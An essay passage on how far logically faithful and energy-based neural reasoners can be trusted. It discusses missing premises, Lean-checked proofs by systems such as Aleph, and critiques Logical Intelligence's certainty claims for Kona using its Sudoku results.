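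The rules of Sudoku don't help a system read the clues, because swapping every 1 and 2 in a valid grid gives another valid grid. The correct digits for the empty cells could in principle have shown which digit each image represents, but SATNet failed to use them. Sever Topan and colleagues overcame this in 2021 by first training the image-reading part without labels. The original failure still shows that a good score on Sudoku with typed digits is weak evidence that a system will succeed when it also has to read the digits from images.

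### Wrong and missing premises

A system can read its inputs correctly and still apply a false rule. If a lender encodes the rule "people from this district don't repay loans", a faithful network will apply it to every applicant from the district. An auditor can find the rule more easily than in an ordinary network, but must still recognise that it is false or unfair.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense expect expert knowledge to be incomplete and to contain errors, so they want training to be able to revise it. This makes guarantees harder to keep, because a proof about the original weights no longer applies once training changes a rule. Freezing the rule preserves the proof but also any errors in the rule. People can instead revise the written premises and build the network again, which keeps the proof but requires them to decide on each change.

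The harm from a missing premise depends on how people use the system. In classical logic, leaving out a true premise only removes conclusions, and those that remain are still true. Suppose a factory's only encoded rule is "if the pump is on, the valve is open". From "the valve is closed", the network can correctly infer that the pump is off, whatever other rules are missing.

Suppose the factory uses the same network to approve actions, and accepts any state with the lowest possible energy. The network encodes its one premise faithfully, but nobody has encoded the rule "if the tank is full, the pump is off". A state with the pump on, the valve open and the tank full breaks no encoded rule, so the network approves it and the tank overflows.

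With default rules, a missing premise can also cause false conclusions. If the penguin network lacks the rule about penguins, it concludes that penguins fly.

### Checking the conclusion instead

If the goal is a correct conclusion, one can check the conclusion and ignore how the system found it. The proof assistant Lean, for example, combines a language for writing theorems and proofs with a program that rejects any proof containing an invalid step. The program applies the same check whether the proof comes from a mathematician, a faithful Boltzmann machine or a language model that guesses.

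AI systems were producing such proofs in large numbers by 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover*, a company page about its Aleph system, reports Lean-checked proofs of all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a North American undergraduate mathematics competition. The average proof took about six hours, cost $74 and ran to 924 lines. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and many of those calls presumably found errors. Those errors don't matter to someone who uses the final proof, because Lean has accepted every step. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* describes a freely available model that solved 587 of the same problems and found five previously unknown bugs across 57 code repositories.

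Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. Aleph found 28 PutnamBench problems whose formal version didn't match the English one. The company checked the corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all. Until then, a valid proof of the wrong statement would have counted as a solution. A checked proof can therefore still rest on wrong premises, but people only have to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

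Defenders of faithful networks can reply that many conclusions have no formal statement to check. For example, a Lean proof cannot settle whether a blurred shape in a photograph is a pedestrian. Even Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can yet formally verify most AI outputs.

This reply supports hand-built networks less than it seems to, because they also need formal premises. Once someone has written the premises and conclusion in propositional logic, a proof checker can check a proof that connects them. Faithful rules would add more in a system that reasons about things nobody has formalised, such as a language model comparing two witness statements. A reliable disjunctive syllogism would be valuable there, but the circuit evidence so far doesn't show that language models have one.

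A second reply is that a checked proof is little evidence of what the system will do next. As of May 2026, Aleph had solved 99.4% of PutnamBench but only 27 of the 55 problems on Lean's own public leaderboard, which verifies solutions automatically. A user who accepts only checked proofs is safe from false theorems but can't know in advance which problems the system will solve. This matters most for systems that have to act. A controller with a tenth of a second to respond can't wait six hours for a proof. But a proof about the controller itself, completed before installation, would cover all its later decisions.

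The second reply seems right to me in principle, and it is the best reason to keep working on faithful inference. But for a single formal conclusion, an external check is usually easier to get and gives stronger assurance than any knowledge of the network.

### Kona and its claims of certainty

Logical Intelligence, the company behind Aleph, also sells an energy-based reasoner called Kona. When the company announced Kona in January 2026, it planned pilots in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. It said it builds systems for uses where behaviour must be "provably correct rather than statistically likely". It also appointed Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to chair its technical research board. LeCun has long argued that reasoning should consist of minimising an energy function.

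Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes the energy as a learned score, where a lower value means that a candidate is more consistent with the constraints. It says such a score is useful "even if imperfectly" accurate, because it can guide repairs to a half-finished plan. This is a sensible way to design a search, but it doesn't prove that the resulting plan is correct. The company claims more in *Kona 1.0*, which carries the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" and says that Kona "replaces trust with proof".

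Kona's published figures come from a Sudoku demonstration that its company, Logical Intelligence, runs itself. *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (Logical Intelligence, 2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in an average of 313 milliseconds. Kona had solved nearly 13,000 puzzles by then, which implies roughly 500 failures. A group of leading language models solved 2% overall, and the best, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%.

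The company stopped the language models from running code, since they could otherwise have written a program to solve the puzzles. This restriction makes sense for comparing how the models search unaided, but it is less relevant to trust, because someone who needs a correct grid would allow the program or use an ordinary symbolic solver. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also released newer models by May. The energy-based system in *Energy-Based Reasoners* scored 99.9% on a different set of hard puzzles, and that paper explains how the system was trained and tested. Logical Intelligence has described only in general terms how Kona works.

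Logical Intelligence's *Kona 1.0* demonstration lets anyone enter a Sudoku, but there appear to be no independent benchmark results for Kona as of early December 2026. The independently checked results are for Aleph, which Logical Intelligence said in December 2025 was "built on top of an LLM". The company has since described Aleph as coordinating calls to Kona, language models and other tools, but its published scores don't show how much Kona contributed.

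Even if Kona contributed a great deal, Lean would still be the source of the certainty. Jiang (2025) started a thread on the Lean community's forum, *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, asking whether "energy-based" meant something like a deep Boltzmann machine. Another participant was disappointed that the company's announcement didn't credit Lean, which was very likely providing all of the certainty.

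### Why determinism and low energy are not validity

In September 2026, Logical Intelligence's strategy chief, Patrick Hillmann, promoted Kona on a podcast. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of the interview, says that energy-based models always select the lowest-energy outcome and so give "deterministic and repeatable results".

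A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. This makes it easier to audit, because engineers can reproduce an error and confirm that they have fixed it. But it can also make the same mistake every time. For example, the two-unit network for "if A then B" always wrongly reported A when its tied units switched on. Language models can be deterministic too, if they always choose the most probable next word and the hardware repeats the calculation exactly.

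The Sudoku results also cast doubt on the claim that Kona always selects the lowest-energy outcome. If it did, and if the lowest-energy grids were exactly the correct ones, it would solve every puzzle that has a solution. Some failures may have come from impossible puzzles that visitors entered. In every other failure, either the search missed the minimum or the energy function was wrong.

Low energy guarantees even less when the rules are learned from data. In Hillmann's example, a customer supplies data on stable and unstable molecules, and Kona learns what the stable ones have in common and searches for new ones. Suppose the learned energy function gives a very low value to only one unstable molecule in a million. A billion unstable candidates would still include about a thousand such mistakes, and a search for low energy would favour them. If fewer than a thousand stable molecules scored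 as low, most of the lowest-energy candidates would be unstable, and a laboratory would have to test them.

When the constraints are explicit, a user can check a proposed answer directly. A completed Sudoku grid needs 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, plus a comparison with the clues. A user who runs these checks can accept a correct grid from Kona without trusting its energy function. The checks show that the grid obeys the rules, but not that it is the only solution.

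The table sets out the assurance that each sense of faithfulness gives and the check it requires, with an externally checked proof for comparison.

| Property | Assurance | Check required | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful encoding | The lowest-energy states are exactly the logical models of the premises | A proof about the translation, or a comparison of all valuations in a small network, with the weights unchanged since | Whether the running network finds those states |
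| Faithful inference | The network reports exactly the conclusions that follow from the premises | A faithful encoding, plus a proof that the search and the method of reading off conclusions are exact | Whether the premises are true and complete, and whether the inputs mean what the labels say |
| Learned faithfulness | Both properties hold after training, including on unfamiliar premises | A mapping fixed in advance, plus a proof or exhaustive test covering the whole class of premises | The same questions about premises and inputs, and anything outside that class |
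| Externally checked proof | One conclusion follows from its formal premises | A proof checker, plus a person who confirms that the formal statement is the intended one | Every other conclusion the system may reach |
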